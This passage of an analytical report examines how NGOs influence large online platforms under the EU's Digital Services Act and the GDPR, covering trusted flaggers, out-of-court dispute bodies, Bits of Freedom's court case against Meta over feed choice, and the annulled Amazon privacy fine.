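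Olson thought that large groups overcome free-riding only through compulsion or through benefits reserved for members, which he called selective incentives. A union can offer insurance and a consumer association product tests, but a digital rights group has little it can reserve for members. When Bits of Freedom won its court order against Meta, every user in the Netherlands gained the right to a lasting choice of feed, including those who had never heard of the organisation.

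On a strict reading of Olson, such a group should hardly exist. It does because some people give out of conviction and foundations pay costs that users would not. Foundation funding solves Olson's problem but creates the dependence that troubles Siapera and Farries. The law can also help by letting one organisation sue on behalf of everyone. The benefit is still as widely spread, but only one organisation has to act, so Olson's logic applies fully where groups can only lobby and less where they can go to court.

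### How participation works under the DSA

The fullest evidence on what groups can do in practice comes from Correia de Carvalho and Griffin, who held a workshop in Paris with 14 participants and conducted 21 interviews. Three people took part in both, so the study covers 32 people. The researchers chose the workshop participants from a list of 110 candidates, aiming for variety rather than a representative sample. They kept to online hate speech, abuse and harassment so that they could include people who knew the problem but not the law. The group ranged from staff of digital rights NGOs to an investigative journalist and a former content moderator who organises other moderators. Six of the interviews focused on people far from Brussels, such as grassroots organisers and groups in smaller or poorer member states.

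Participants described six main ways of influencing how platforms deal with systemic risks:

| Method | Its attraction | The main complaint about it |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing research | It backs up every other method | Few groups can produce the large statistical studies that the Commission prefers |
| Lobbying companies | It can bring out information | Sympathetic staff are too junior to change anything |
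| Lobbying regulators and lawmakers | Their aims sometimes match the group's | They seldom explain what they did with the advice |
| Strategic litigation | A win forces a change, and even a defeat costs the company money | It is expensive, and a bad ruling can set the cause back |
| Complaints to regulators | They are cheaper and easier than lawsuits | The regulator decides whether anything happens |
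| Media campaigns | Companies and officials notice bad publicity | One participant found that shaming companies now works less well, given the politics of the United States |

Researchers described platforms that asked for their findings and never mentioned them again. Some participants thought that platforms had become harder to reach since the EU's Digital Services Act came into force, perhaps because anything a company discloses might now help to prove a breach. If they are right, the law encourages companies to consult civil society but also gives them a reason to avoid doing so. One organisation had moved resources from lobbying companies to suing them.

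The enthusiasm for litigation is a little surprising, because lawyers generally agree that private parties cannot directly enforce the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks in court. Groups get round this by suing under more precise rules, such as those on content moderation, and citing the broader duty in support. Opinion on complaints was less settled. A member of one specialist NGO said they were probably its most successful tactic because they had led to small but concrete changes. The report ranks complaints below lawsuits for impact, but a February 2026 summary by Correia de Carvalho and Griffin lists both among the most promising methods.

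These rankings reflect what participants hoped for rather than what worked. The workshop included people from two organisations that specialise in lawsuits, the Dutch SOMI and the German Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, although others shared their view. Participants often did not know whether the Commission had used their evidence, so they could have had more or less influence than they thought.

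A small qualitative study can show that an obstacle exists and how it works. If moderators' representatives report that nobody invites them to consultations, those consultations lack people with expert knowledge. But the study cannot show how common the obstacle is across Europe, or whether people working on elections or consumer fraud would rank the six methods in the same order. It is also likely to miss groups that have given up on the DSA. Siapera and Farries's five interviews are an even weaker basis for generalising. Both studies also draw on the same small professional world, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

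### The price of being heard

Groups with good contacts among regulators have to decide how close to get to them. One interviewee was glad that the DSA mentions civil society but found that helping with enforcement made it harder to criticise the Commission, which had unstated expectations about their conduct. Specialist NGOs worried that friendly relations would make them lose their independence, or at least appear to. Groups without contacts worried about being too distant from regulators. A representative of content moderators thought a formal invitation would give them "validity", since regulators tend to ignore people they have never met.

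Another interviewee's organisation had never worked on children's rights. To stay relevant, it planned to approach officials about child protection, which they wanted to discuss, and then raise women's and trans rights. Siapera and Farries's theory predicts this sort of translation, though the interviewee saw it as a way to keep the original cause alive.

Correia de Carvalho and Griffin classify the inequalities among groups using the philosopher Nancy Fraser's theory that justice requires that people be able to take part in public life as equals. They need material resources, access to the places where decisions are made, and recognition, meaning that others take what they say there seriously.

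Even the best-known groups are short of resources. A participant from a well-connected free speech NGO said that some colleagues had stopped engaging with platforms because they had no impact to report to funders. Another participant had seen one funder pay for two coalitions with opposing positions. Travel to Brussels and meetings in English are a further burden for groups in southern and eastern Europe.

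Access depends heavily on personal connections. After the Romanian elections, 19 Romanian organisations published a letter criticising the platforms, the Commission and their national regulator for their handling of the DSA. A well-connected researcher who read it recognised none of the names. An organiser of grassroots groups said the barrier to entry was too high and thought regulators should seek out affected communities themselves.

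Lack of recognition is harder to prove. Several participants believed that the Commission preferred statistics to testimony and picked out evidence that suited its existing priorities. Others praised its openness, but they were mostly well-resourced NGOs and a researcher whose consortium works closely with it. The Commission might answer that a case against a rich company needs evidence that will survive in court. That is a good reason to want statistics for a prosecution, but a weaker reason to rely on them when deciding which harms to look for.

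Unlike Siapera and Farries, Correia de Carvalho and Griffin treat most of this as something regulators could fix. They recommend that the Commission make serious consultation a condition of complying with the DSA, pay for poorer groups to take part, and accept accounts of people's experience as evidence. Both pairs describe much the same weakness, but they disagree over whether it follows from civil society's position in a market economy or from budgets and habits that could change. If regulators adopted the recommendations and the same few NGOs still dominated, with as little effect on the platforms, Siapera and Farries's structural explanation would look much stronger.

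### Opposition and coalitions

Foucault left room for resistance, which he called counter-conduct, and Siapera and Farries accept that groups can use their position to refuse the terms they are offered. Some of their informants avoid any meeting that platforms attend. Groups can also challenge the institutions that consult them. Well-connected NGOs told Correia de Carvalho and Griffin that they criticise the Commission in the press partly to prove that they still can. One complainant went to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions. In November 2025 she found that the Commission should not presume that platforms' risk assessment reports are confidential when someone asks to see them. Her findings do not bind the Commission, but the complaint put pressure on it through another EU body.

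A boycott of consultations might also work, since companies and regulators seem to value civil society's approval. But groups would have to act together, because if one NGO walks out, another with less to lose can replace it and the consultation looks much the same. Siapera and Farries suggest a milder version, in which groups agree on strict terms for dealing with platforms and publicise them loudly.

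Civil society groups usually try to overcome their weakness by forming coalitions. European Digital Rights (EDRi) links 58 organisations, and participants said that such networks save time, share expertise and introduce small groups to officials. Olson's collective action problem is easier to solve among a few dozen organisations that meet regularly than among millions of users, because members notice who does nothing. But some of the most active participants complained that there were too many meetings, which funders expect them to attend, and that the consensus follows the larger groups' priorities. Many preferred small, temporary coalitions with one concrete goal, which fits Olson's view that small groups are better at acting together.

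### Break-up, public ownership and community control

Pessimists who think reform strengthens the platforms want to change who owns or runs them. Governments could break up a company, turn it into a public utility, or support services that communities run for themselves.

A government can break up a company without civil society's help. The American telephone monopoly AT&T split up in 1984 after an antitrust suit by the Justice Department. But in November 2025 a federal judge rejected the Federal Trade Commission's attempt to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp. On Olson's reasoning, a break-up is also a harder political fight than a dispute over a setting, because the company stands to lose far more while each user's stake remains small. Officials who take on that fight would probably need the organised public support that pessimists say is missing. After a break-up, the successor companies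 might still earn their money from the same sort of feed, and somebody would have to monitor each one.

Public ownership would put the state in charge of what people see, so users would need independent groups able to challenge the state. Community control depends on civil society by definition. CIVICUS's *Participation and Co-Governance* proposes giving users and affected communities a real say over data, moderation and spending. It cites Decidim, a platform for public participation, vTaiwan, a Taiwanese process for making policy online, and community moderation panels on federated social networks, which consist of connected but separately run servers. CIVICUS admits that none of these models fits the digital world perfectly. It also warns that a small group can make the decisions even when a service is technically decentralised, and asks how people will keep taking part when resources are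 scarce. The example of Reddit's unpaid moderators suggests that some will do so for years, though the company pays for the servers.

The best argument for the radical position is that an NGO that spends a year commenting on risk reports cannot spend it campaigning for a break-up, and the reports may change nothing. Siapera and Farries would have groups do both, working on the deeper inequalities alongside tighter rules for dealing with platforms and regulators. The informant who wanted to dismantle the platforms' business model already had reason to keep working with them, because human rights activists under authoritarian governments depend on the platforms for their work and the informant's own organisation acts as their link to the companies.

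## The case that NGO influence is itself unaccountable

Some critics worry about what happens when NGOs succeed in influencing platforms. Nobody elects an NGO's staff, their salaries may depend on a few foundations or a ministry, and the posts they ask platforms to remove are often lawful. When a platform agrees to such a request, one unelected organisation has influenced another's decision about public speech. Legal scholars and the Trump administration both raise this concern, but they accuse NGOs of different things.

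### Who speaks for users

A large platform's rules on hate speech or nudity apply to more people than most national laws, and those people had no vote on them. Companies try to regain trust by consulting civil society groups and publicising the consultations. The US constitution stops the government from writing most such rules, so some scholars and lawmakers want to make companies consult more. They hope this will make private rules more democratic without putting officials in charge.

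In 2022 the legal scholar Brenda Dvoskin published a study based on more than 60 interviews with advocates and company representatives. She found that groups favouring stricter speech rules had recently been more effective than groups that thought restrictions harmed free expression. This complicates the case for consultation, whose supporters tend to assume that varied groups will bring varied views. Dvoskin doubted that the stricter side had succeeded by passing on a public demand for stricter rules. She thought it had made better use of legal arguments and settled on a firmer lobbying agenda.

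In Dvoskin's account, advocates gravitated towards whichever legal framework suited their cause, and the available legal texts affected what they thought of asking for. Supporters of consultation tend to picture it as happening outside the law, because American courts and legislators mostly leave platforms' speech rules alone. But the law's influence means that a consultation can include dozens of organisations and still lean one way, for reasons unconnected with what users want. A company that presents the resulting rule as the wish of civil society is claiming a mandate it does not have.

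Olson's logic of collective action may help explain the imbalance. People targeted by hateful posts often already have an organisation, while those whose posts a stricter rule would remove are scattered, and most don't know in advance that it will affect them.

Interviews with insiders are good evidence of how the lobbying worked but weaker evidence of what the public wanted, which would take surveys to establish. The NGOs' advantage may also have been temporary. *Article 22 Digital Services Act* (van de Kerkhof, 2025) notes that Alphabet and Meta have been withdrawing from content moderation to win political favour. If companies can drop stricter rules when a government dislikes them, the groups that asked for those rules had less power than their earlier successes suggested. Dvoskin herself ended with proposals to strengthen consultation.

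### The charge of censorship

The Trump administration and its allies accuse NGOs of belonging to a "censorship-industrial complex". They say that officials who are barred from censoring speech themselves fund or encourage NGOs and researchers to flag unwelcome posts, which platforms then remove. They add that voters and judges never get to review the result. The administration has acted on this view, for example by imposing visa bans on NGO staff.

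The charge rests on a sound legal principle, that a government may not evade a ban on censorship by pressuring a private company. The main American test was Murthy v. Missouri, which concerned White House requests that platforms take down Covid-19 misinformation. As van de Kerkhof recounts, an appeals court found that officials had coerced the platforms or at least significantly encouraged them. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so it never decided whether there had been coercion. Israel's Supreme Court ruled on the substance in a case about police requests to platforms. It held that such requests are acts of state and need a legal basis, but it found no direct violation of free speech without proof that the platform had given up its own judgement.

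European critics aim the same charge at the DSA's trusted flaggers. The Brussels Signal opinion piece *Brussels is finishing its censorship machine* (2026) complains that flaggers must be independent of platforms but not of governments, and that police units may qualify. ADF International, a conservative Christian legal group, speaks of "censorship-by-proxy", according to Brussels Signal (2025). heise online's *Digital Services Act* reports that critics in Germany have called the flaggers an opinion police.

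Dvoskin's argument does not depend on government involvement and would hold even if every group were sincere and privately funded. The censorship charge, by contrast, depends on evidence that the state was behind a request and that the platform felt unable to refuse. Without that evidence, an NGO that asks a company to remove a post is exercising its own freedom of speech, and the company can say no.

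The charge also treats NGOs as a single bloc. In 2024 the EU commissioner Thierry Breton wrote to X about riots in Britain and a live conversation between Donald Trump and the platform's owner, Elon Musk. Three prominent digital rights groups responded with a statement, Access Now's *Commissioner Breton*, telling him to stop politicising the DSA.

### Trusted flaggers

The formal roles that EU law gives private bodies offer a test of both arguments. The Digital Services Coordinator of the country where an organisation is based grants trusted flagger status, which then holds throughout the EU. According to the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, applicants must show that they

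- have expertise in detecting a particular kind of illegal content;
- are independent of the platforms;
- work diligently, accurately and objectively.

None of the DSA's criteria for trusted flaggers concerns an organisation's members or how it chooses its leaders, although Ayres and Braithwaite thought internal democracy essential for any group with public powers. The DSA requires flaggers to have expertise, but they need not represent anyone.

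A flagger's notice must explain why the content is illegal and where it is. The platform must give the notice priority and review it without undue delay, but it makes its own decision and may leave the content up. The flagger publishes a yearly report on how many notices it sent, what they concerned and what the platforms did. If a flagger sends many inaccurate notices, a platform can report it to the coordinator, which can suspend the flagger's status during an investigation and then withdraw it.

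National coordinators had certified 90 flaggers in 22 member states by 6 November 2026, according to *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (Jahangir, 2026). Many are not NGOs. They include private anti-piracy firms, copyright holders and a handful of public bodies, such as financial supervisors that report scams. The consumer group Euroconsumers (2026) estimates that flaggers send about 0.1 per cent of the notices that very large platforms receive. That small share is hard to reconcile with the idea of a censorship machine, though a small number of notices could still matter if they concentrated on political speech and platforms accepted them without checking.

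Van de Kerkhof found little direct evidence of such rubber-stamping, because platforms publish so little about what they remove. The closest comparison comes from an earlier German law that recognised expert complaint bodies. Platforms removed 18 per cent of what these bodies reported and 14 per cent of what individuals reported. Expertise could explain a gap of that size, and most of the experts' complaints led to no removal. The evidence on copyright is more worrying. A 2017 study found that platforms removed far more when rights holders used privileged channels, often without much review. These figures may exaggerate the risk to political speech, because it is usually easier to tell whether a film is pirated than whether a political post is illegal.

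The main protection for lawful speech is that a trusted flagger's notice under the DSA may concern only illegal content. Van de Kerkhof identifies several ways around this limit. Amazon, Facebook and Instagram said they would bring certified flaggers into their existing reporting systems, which also accept reports under the companies' own rules. Those rules forbid much lawful speech, and reports made under them need not appear in the flagger's annual report.

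Suppose a flagger reports a post as illegal hate speech and the platform removes it. The author appeals, and the platform decides that the post was legal but broke its own rules. The post stays down, and the appeal gives the regulator no reason to investigate the flagger. The author may never learn that a flagger was involved, because the platform doesn't have to say so.

Differences in national law add to the problem. A flagger certified in Hungary, where some LGBT-related content is illegal, could report the same content in countries where it is lawful. The platform would then have to notice the difference and block the post only in Hungary.

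The flaggers themselves describe a role with little power. *There is literally zero funding* (Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin, 2026) reports interviews with representatives of seven of them. One organisation had spent more than 200 hours on its application. Another could report only ten links at a time on one platform, through a page that expired after an hour. When shown the EU's public data on platforms' moderation decisions, one participant thought it included fewer than ten of their organisation's reports, although the organisation had sent tens. If the data is that incomplete, the public can't check the flaggers or the platforms.

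Regulators had their own doubts from the start. Democracy Reporting International's *From Policy to Practice* describes three focus groups held in autumn 2024 with 12 people, eight of them from national regulators in six small and medium-sized member states. Participants had little confidence in the system and thought its incentives were poorly designed. One asked, "Why would an NGO work for free?" Some competent organisations could not afford to apply, and in some countries the authorities had repeatedly rejected even well-established ones.

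Only ten flaggers existed then, so the later growth shows that the status attracts applicants. But Sekwenz and colleagues found organisations doing the work with no extra money. If NGOs can't afford the role, more of it will go to bodies with a commercial interest or public funding, which would strengthen both objections.

The best evidence for the censorship critics concerns a public agency. On 27 October 2026 the Commission proposed that the EU's border agency, Frontex, monitor public social media posts, including some connected with disinformation, and seek trusted flagger status. According to Jahangir, Frontex could also ask national authorities to order a platform to remove content or hand over information about a user. A platform may therefore reasonably treat a notice from Frontex as an order.

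The Commission's own draft guidelines, published in May 2026, recommend that authorities able to issue removal orders should not also be flaggers. Frontex would only request such orders, so the wording may not cover it, even if the purpose does. *European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status Is A Threat* (Gullo, 2026) reports that twenty-eight rights groups, including the American digital rights group EFF, asked the Commission to withdraw the plan. Their objection resembles that of critics who accuse NGOs of censorship, but here NGOs are making it against a government body.

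### Out-of-court dispute bodies

Users can go to a certified body instead of a court to challenge a platform's decision to remove a post, suspend an account or leave a reported post up. National coordinators certify these bodies for independence and expertise, and can withdraw the certificate. Nine operate in eight member states, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues. Eder and Russo work for one of the nine, User Rights in Berlin.

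Hungary's dispute body is statutory, while Appeals Centre Europe, in Dublin, started with a grant from the trust that runs the Oversight Board, the content review panel that Meta created and funded, according to Tech Policy Press' *What We Can Learn From the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*. Platforms pay for the proceedings, and users generally pay nothing. A body that depends on fees has some reason to attract cases, and perhaps to decide them in ways that encourage other users to apply. Platforms can protect themselves, however, because the decisions do not bind them and they need only engage in good faith.

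Published success rates vary widely, mainly because the bodies count different things. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) summarises the Commission's figures, which cover more than 1,800 cases across the bodies. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) contains the largest recent count.

| Source of the figures | Cases | Platform's decision overturned |
|---|---|---|
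| Commission, February 2026 | More than 1,800 reviewed | 52% of resolved disputes |
| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026, all decisions | 10,285 | 88% |
| The same, only where it saw the content | 2,907 | 59% |
| User Rights, 2025, all concluded proceedings | 8,749 received, 4,281 of them inadmissible | 84.4% |
| The same, only after substantive legal review | Not given | 72.1% |

The gap between 88 and 59 per cent comes from default decisions. When a platform does not supply the disputed content, the Appeals Centre usually finds for the user without judging the case. This happened in 72 per cent of its decisions. The 59 per cent is the better guide to platforms' mistakes, but it covers only decisions that users cared enough to appeal, so it does not show that platforms get most of their decisions wrong. Platforms' own appeal systems, which handle far more cases, reversed about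 30 per cent of 165 million contested decisions, according to Pingen.

The Appeals Centre's figures also bear on whether such bodies push platforms towards removing more speech. In 44 per cent of eligible disputes people wanted an account restored, and in another 16 per cent a removed post, while 39 per cent asked the platform to take something down. But of the 2,907 decisions the Centre based on the actual content, more than 2,100 concerned posts that the platform had left up. The Centre sided with the complainant in 63 per cent of these, which comes to roughly 1,300 findings that a post should have come down. They make up about three-quarters of all the cases in which it overturned a platform after seeing the content.

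The imbalance comes largely from missing evidence. The Centre can view a reported post that is still online through the user's link, but only the platform can show what led to an account's suspension, and the Centre received that content in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible suspension cases. Dvoskin found a tilt towards restriction that came from better lobbying. Here a similar tilt arises even though most users ask for the opposite, and the platforms could correct much of it by sending the content. The Centre also judges posts mainly by the platform's own rules, so it seldom imposes an outside group's idea of acceptable speech.

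Many of these decisions have little effect. Across the platforms User Rights dealt with, 64.9 per cent of cases ended in line with its recommendation. Eder and colleagues report that the figure was close to 90 per cent at TikTok but about 13 per cent at Meta. At that rate, such a body can do little to censor or protect Facebook users.

### Replies to the objection

Defenders of NGOs often reply that platforms are unelected too. This is a fair answer to anyone who would exclude NGOs, because companies that already listen to advertisers and governments would then make the decisions. But Dvoskin's case against the claim that consultation makes a platform's rules democratic still holds, since adding one unelected party to another gives users no vote.

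Another reply is that NGOs only advise while others decide. This is legally correct for trusted flaggers and dispute bodies, and the German removal figures and Meta's 13 per cent suggest that it is often true in practice. But it also weakens the optimists' case, because NGOs cannot counterbalance a platform that can ignore their advice. As NGOs gain power, it becomes more important to ask who can hold them to account.

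Lawsuits partly answer the objection that NGOs are unaccountable. An NGO that sues can force a company to change only by persuading a judge, in public, to apply a law that elected politicians passed, and the company can appeal. The objection is therefore weakest where NGOs have the most legal power, and stronger where they influence a company in private. *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) reports that a Commission study found 47 voluntary flagging schemes outside the DSA. Platforms ran 31 of them, and the organisers often chose flaggers by reputation. Companies do not have to disclose who has this access. Van de Kerkhof notes that they tend to publicise their dealings with NGOs and say less about those with governments and copyright holders.

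Disclosing funding sources helps outsiders look for bias, but it gives users no say in what an organisation does. All seven organisations that Sekwenz and colleagues studied already publish their funding sources, which for some include platforms. INHOPE, a network of hotlines for reporting child abuse images, receives money from Meta and TikTok. The Austrian regulator has certified two flaggers with some platform funding, judging the sums too small to matter.

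Van de Kerkhof also proposes that platforms tell users which flagger reported their post. He suggests a fund, paid for by the largest platforms and run by the Commission, to support certified flaggers. This would make NGOs less dependent on donors, but it would also make them dependent on the Commission, which they are supposed to watch.

Other proposals focus on the state. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Submission on the Draft Commission Guidelines on Trusted Flaggers* proposes that platforms publish separate figures for notices from government-affiliated and other flaggers, and would require flaggers to disclose how they stay independent of the police. The organisation, whose members include technology companies as well as NGOs, also wants to exclude law enforcement bodies and end indefinite flagger status, according to CADE's *The Global Network Initiative calls for tighter safeguards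 for government-trusted flaggers*. A time limit would come closest to what Ayres and Braithwaite wanted, because a group that expects a review has to keep justifying its position.

Citizens' assemblies address Dvoskin's point more directly. The Belfer Center's *Towards Platform Democracy* proposes that platforms hand difficult policy questions to a group of users chosen by lottery to match the population. In its example, Facebook asks roughly 100 Americans which political adverts it should allow. The company pays an independent organiser a fixed sum. Participants spend several paid weekends hearing from experts, NGOs, politicians and the company, then discuss and vote on proposals. Facebook promises beforehand to adopt any proposal that wins more than 70 per cent of the vote, or at least to explain publicly why it rejects one that wins more than half.

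NGOs would be witnesses in such an assembly, and well-organised groups would have to persuade a representative sample of the public. Ireland has used the method for abortion and South Korea for nuclear power. It is more promising than a referendum, since hardly any users took part when Facebook put its rules to a vote. But the company would still choose the question and decide whether to make the promise. Without legal backing, the assembly would be another form of consultation, though with a better claim to speak for users.

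A hundred people meeting at weekends also can't judge individual notices, which need specialists. The remaining defects in that work are authors who don't know who reported them, reports that come in under company rules, and flaggers that belong to the state. The Commission planned to adopt guidelines in the second half of 2026 that could narrow some of these gaps, but they will not bind the national regulators that certify the flaggers.

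## What complaints and lawsuits have changed

When an NGO goes to court or to a regulator, outsiders can see from dated documents what it asked for, what it got and how long the company resisted. About four months after Bits of Freedom sued Meta, Instagram and Facebook had a new design, but only in the Netherlands. Complaints to data protection authorities have led to fines of hundreds of millions of euros, though often only after four to six years, and companies have yet to pay many of the largest.

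### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

The dispute began in April 2025, when the Dutch group Bits of Freedom and other European NGOs complained to Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator and Digital Services Coordinator, that Facebook and Instagram prevented users from keeping a feed that did not rely on profiling. According to Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*, Bits of Freedom also put its demands to Meta, which refused them, and talks failed. Dutch law requires a group that sues on behalf of others to consult its opponent first. Meta later argued that Bits of Freedom had not consulted it properly, but the court rejected this argument.

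In September 2025 Bits of Freedom asked the Amsterdam District Court for a provisional order, which a Dutch judge can give without a full trial. It wanted the order in force before the parliamentary election of 29 October.

Meta offered a feed without profiling, as Article 38 of the DSA requires of very large services, but Bits of Freedom objected to how it did so. Article 27 requires platforms to make the switch between versions of their recommender system directly and easily accessible, and Article 25 bans dark patterns, which are designs that mislead users or wear them down. The group argued that Meta broke these rules by half-hiding the switch and by automatically returning users to the profiled feed, including when they moved to another section of the app.

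On 2 October the judge ruled for Bits of Freedom on both points. By Fabbri's account, the judge reasoned that a user who picks the other feed has made a deliberate choice, so opening another part of the app cannot count as a decision to undo it. Making people choose again at every visit causes "choice fatigue" and infringes the autonomy that the DSA protects.

Meta had two weeks to make the choice persist. It also had to make the switch easy to reach on the home page of Instagram's Android app, on Facebook's home page, and in the Reels (short video) sections of both services. For each day it did not fully comply, it would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000, up to a maximum of €5 million. This sort of penalty is meant to enforce an order rather than punish the original breach, so a company that obeys on time pays nothing.

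Meta asked the court to limit any measures to the weeks before the election, and also said the changes would take at least six to twelve months. Fabbri infers from these two arguments that Meta did not intend to comply at all. This may read too much into them, because lawyers often make inconsistent arguments. But the estimate was too high, since most Dutch users had the new design a little over three months after the order.

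On 28 October, the day before the Dutch election, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended enforcement of the order until 31 December, implicitly accepting that a two-week deadline had been unrealistic, and the Dutch voted with the old design in place. Meta says it made the changes on 6 January 2026, six days after the extended deadline. About 4 per cent of users kept the old interface until at least mid-March while Meta, by its own account, dealt with bugs. The appeal judges called this a small percentage but a significant number of people.

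The day before the appeal hearing in January, Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA, saying it would argue the point in a full trial. It still disputed that the matter was urgent. On 10 March the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) held that it was, because the claim aimed to stop a continuing breach and protect users' freedom to gather information. The judges also doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, though Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. They thought the old limit was too weak an incentive, given Meta's finances and how soon the company would reach it.

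Bits of Freedom did not get everything it wanted. The judges thought Instagram users would recognise a small downward arrow as a menu, so they let Meta keep it as the route to the other feed on iPhones. They did not rule on the complaint that people who choose that feed lose useful functions, because the group had not attached a demand to it. They awarded the group €4,697 in costs, though it had asked Meta to cover its full legal bill.

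Bits of Freedom then checked for itself whether Meta was obeying the order. Its *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) describes months of repeated testing, with help from users, lawyers, technical experts and other consumer organisations. Meta released the changes in stages and regularly shows different groups of users different versions of a screen to find out which works best, so a tester who saw the old design could not tell whether it was an experiment, a bug or disobedience. On 26 August the group concluded that Meta now appears to comply with every part of the order.

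Bits of Freedom and Meta were still discussing whether Meta had complied in time. If every day on which some users had the old design counts as a failure to comply fully, the penalty ran from 1 January to at least mid-March. That is about 74 days, or €7.4 million. The old cap would have limited it to €5 million. Bits of Freedom accepts that companies often release changes in stages, but objects when this leaves a company in breach of a court order.

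### Why Meta gave way

The penalty was small relative to Meta's revenue. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of the year, or about $702 million a day. At the March 2026 exchange rate, the company takes in €100,000 every 14 seconds and the full €10 million in about 23 minutes. Even the €100 million that Bits of Freedom wanted would have equaled less than four hours of revenue.

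Worldwide revenue exaggerates what was at stake, though, because the order matters only to Dutch users who want a different feed, and the profiled feed is still the default. The Commission did not know how often people switch, and in August 2025 it was looking for a contractor to find out. Suppose that a million Dutch users stayed on the other feed and each brought in €10 less a year (the figures are invented). Obeying would then lose Meta €10 million a year, and ignoring the order until the penalties reached their cap would save it money within twelve months. If only 50,000 users did so, Meta would lose €500,000 a year, and obeying would be much cheaper. The compliance inequality set out earlier gives no clear prediction here, because G may have been small as well as L.

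Meta had other reasons to obey. The courts could raise the cap, as the appeal judges did in March, and open defiance would have given the Commission an example of deliberate non-compliance. Based on Meta's third-quarter revenue projected over a full year, the maximum DSA fine would be about $15.5 billion. Bits of Freedom chose the target, brought the case and inspected the result, but the threat that made Meta comply came from the courts and perhaps also from the Commission.

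The case is still good evidence of NGO influence, because Meta resisted the change. It refused the group's demands, appealed, and kept its old design in the rest of the EU even after its engineers had built the new one.

### One country at a time

The old feed could still return in the Netherlands if Meta wins its legal challenges. Meta told Reuters it would contest the ruling in "full scale" proceedings and was confident it complied with the DSA (Sterling, 2026, *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*). In May 2026 Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had also taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which reviews whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but does not reassess the facts. Fabbri thinks a win for Bits of Freedom could set a significant precedent across the EU, although courts in other countries would not have to follow it.

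Meta also argued that the Commission and other European regulators, not national courts, should handle the dispute. Fabbri considers this legally unsound, since the DSA leaves room for private claims. Meta has a practical point, because courts in 27 countries could demand 27 different designs. But the Commission had given no official interpretation of how a platform must present the choice of feeds, so users waiting for one would have kept the old design.

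Coimisiún na Meán began inquiries into the recommender feeds on Facebook and Instagram in May 2026, thirteen months after the NGOs' Irish complaint of April 2025. The inquiries cover the same subject as the complaint, but that alone does not show that the complaint prompted them. By July, Meta had asked a court to halt the inquiries (The Irish Times, *Facebook parent Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations*, 2026). Because Meta's EU base is in Ireland, an Irish decision could reach many more users than the Dutch one has.

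### The Amazon fine

The GDPR's system of lead authorities lets a single complaint cover the whole EU, but it also causes delay, as in a case against Amazon. On 28 May 2018, three days after the regulation took effect, the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and about 10,000 people complained to the French data protection authority that Amazon targeted adverts at users without their free consent. The case went to Luxembourg's authority, the CNPD, because Amazon has its EU base there.

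The CNPD opened an investigation in April 2019. In July 2021 it fined Amazon €746 million, then the largest fine under the GDPR, and ordered it to change its practices or pay a further €746,000 for each day of non-compliance. In *Amazon Fined 746 Million Euros Following Our Collective Legal Action* (2021), La Quadrature du Net contrasted the fine with the record of the Irish authority, which had not closed any of four similar complaints against Facebook, Apple, Microsoft and Google.

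Amazon appealed. A first court rejected the appeal on 18 March 2025, according to the CNPD (2025), but on 12 March 2026 Luxembourg's Administrative Court annulled the fine. The judges still confirmed that Amazon had lacked a valid legal basis for using personal data in interest-based advertising, had not informed users properly, and had not fully respected their rights to see, correct and delete their data.

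The fine was overturned because the regulator, the CNPD, had not established that Amazon was at fault or properly considered whether a milder measure would be enough. PPC Land's *Why Amazon no longer has to pay its €746m GDPR fine* (2026) explains that the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in December 2023 that an authority may fine a company only if the company broke the law intentionally or negligently. The CNPD had treated fault as one factor in setting the amount, and it conceded at the hearing that it had never investigated whether Amazon was negligent.

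The CNPD's 2021 decision came before the 2023 judgment, but under EU doctrine the Court of Justice's interpretation of a law applies from the date the law took effect. Older fines in other countries can be challenged on the same ground if the authorities did not consider fault. The CNPD must now decide again whether to fine Amazon. It does not have to prove intent, because negligence is enough, and a company is negligent if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful.

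Amazon changed its practice anyway. Both sides told the court in January 2026 that the company now asks for users' consent to this use of their data, and the CNPD (2026) credits its own action for the change. The regulator is probably right in part, but a court had suspended its corrective order in December 2021, and other regulators had meanwhile been demanding consent from Amazon's competitors. Amazon, which has so far paid no fine, called the penalty disproportionate and welcomed its annulment, Foo (2026) reports in *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine*. La Quadrature du Net had wanted an advertising system based on free consent, and the regulator believes Amazon now has one.

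### noyb's two billion euros

The Vienna NGO noyb, led by the lawyer Max Schrems, mainly files such complaints. It has about twenty staff and more than 5,000 supporting members. In late October 2026 noyb listed 890 cases since it began, 408 of them pending, down from 460 in its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). It attributes fines of about €2 billion to its work, and says authorities have not yet collected many of them because of appeals.

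Three decisions make up about 94 per cent of the total value of fines on noyb's published list. Two fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States and €395 million over advertising and other breaches, and the third fined Google €325 million over adverts disguised as emails in Gmail. The other fines are much smaller, and most took years.

| Company fined | Complaint | Decision | Approximate wait | Fine |
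|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, forced consent | 2018 | 2019 | 1 year | €50m |
| Meta, advertising and other breaches | May 2018 | January 2023 | 4½ years | €395m |
| Criteo, online advertising | December 2018 | June 2023 | 4½ years | €40m |
| Netflix, access to personal data | January 2019 | December 2024 | 6 years | €4.75m |
| Condé Nast, cookies | December 2019 | November 2025 | 6 years | €750,000 |
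| Xandr (Microsoft), advertising data | 2020 | October 2026 | 6 years | €8.5m |
| Fnac Darty, trackers in an app | September 2023 | October 2026 | 3 years | €7m |

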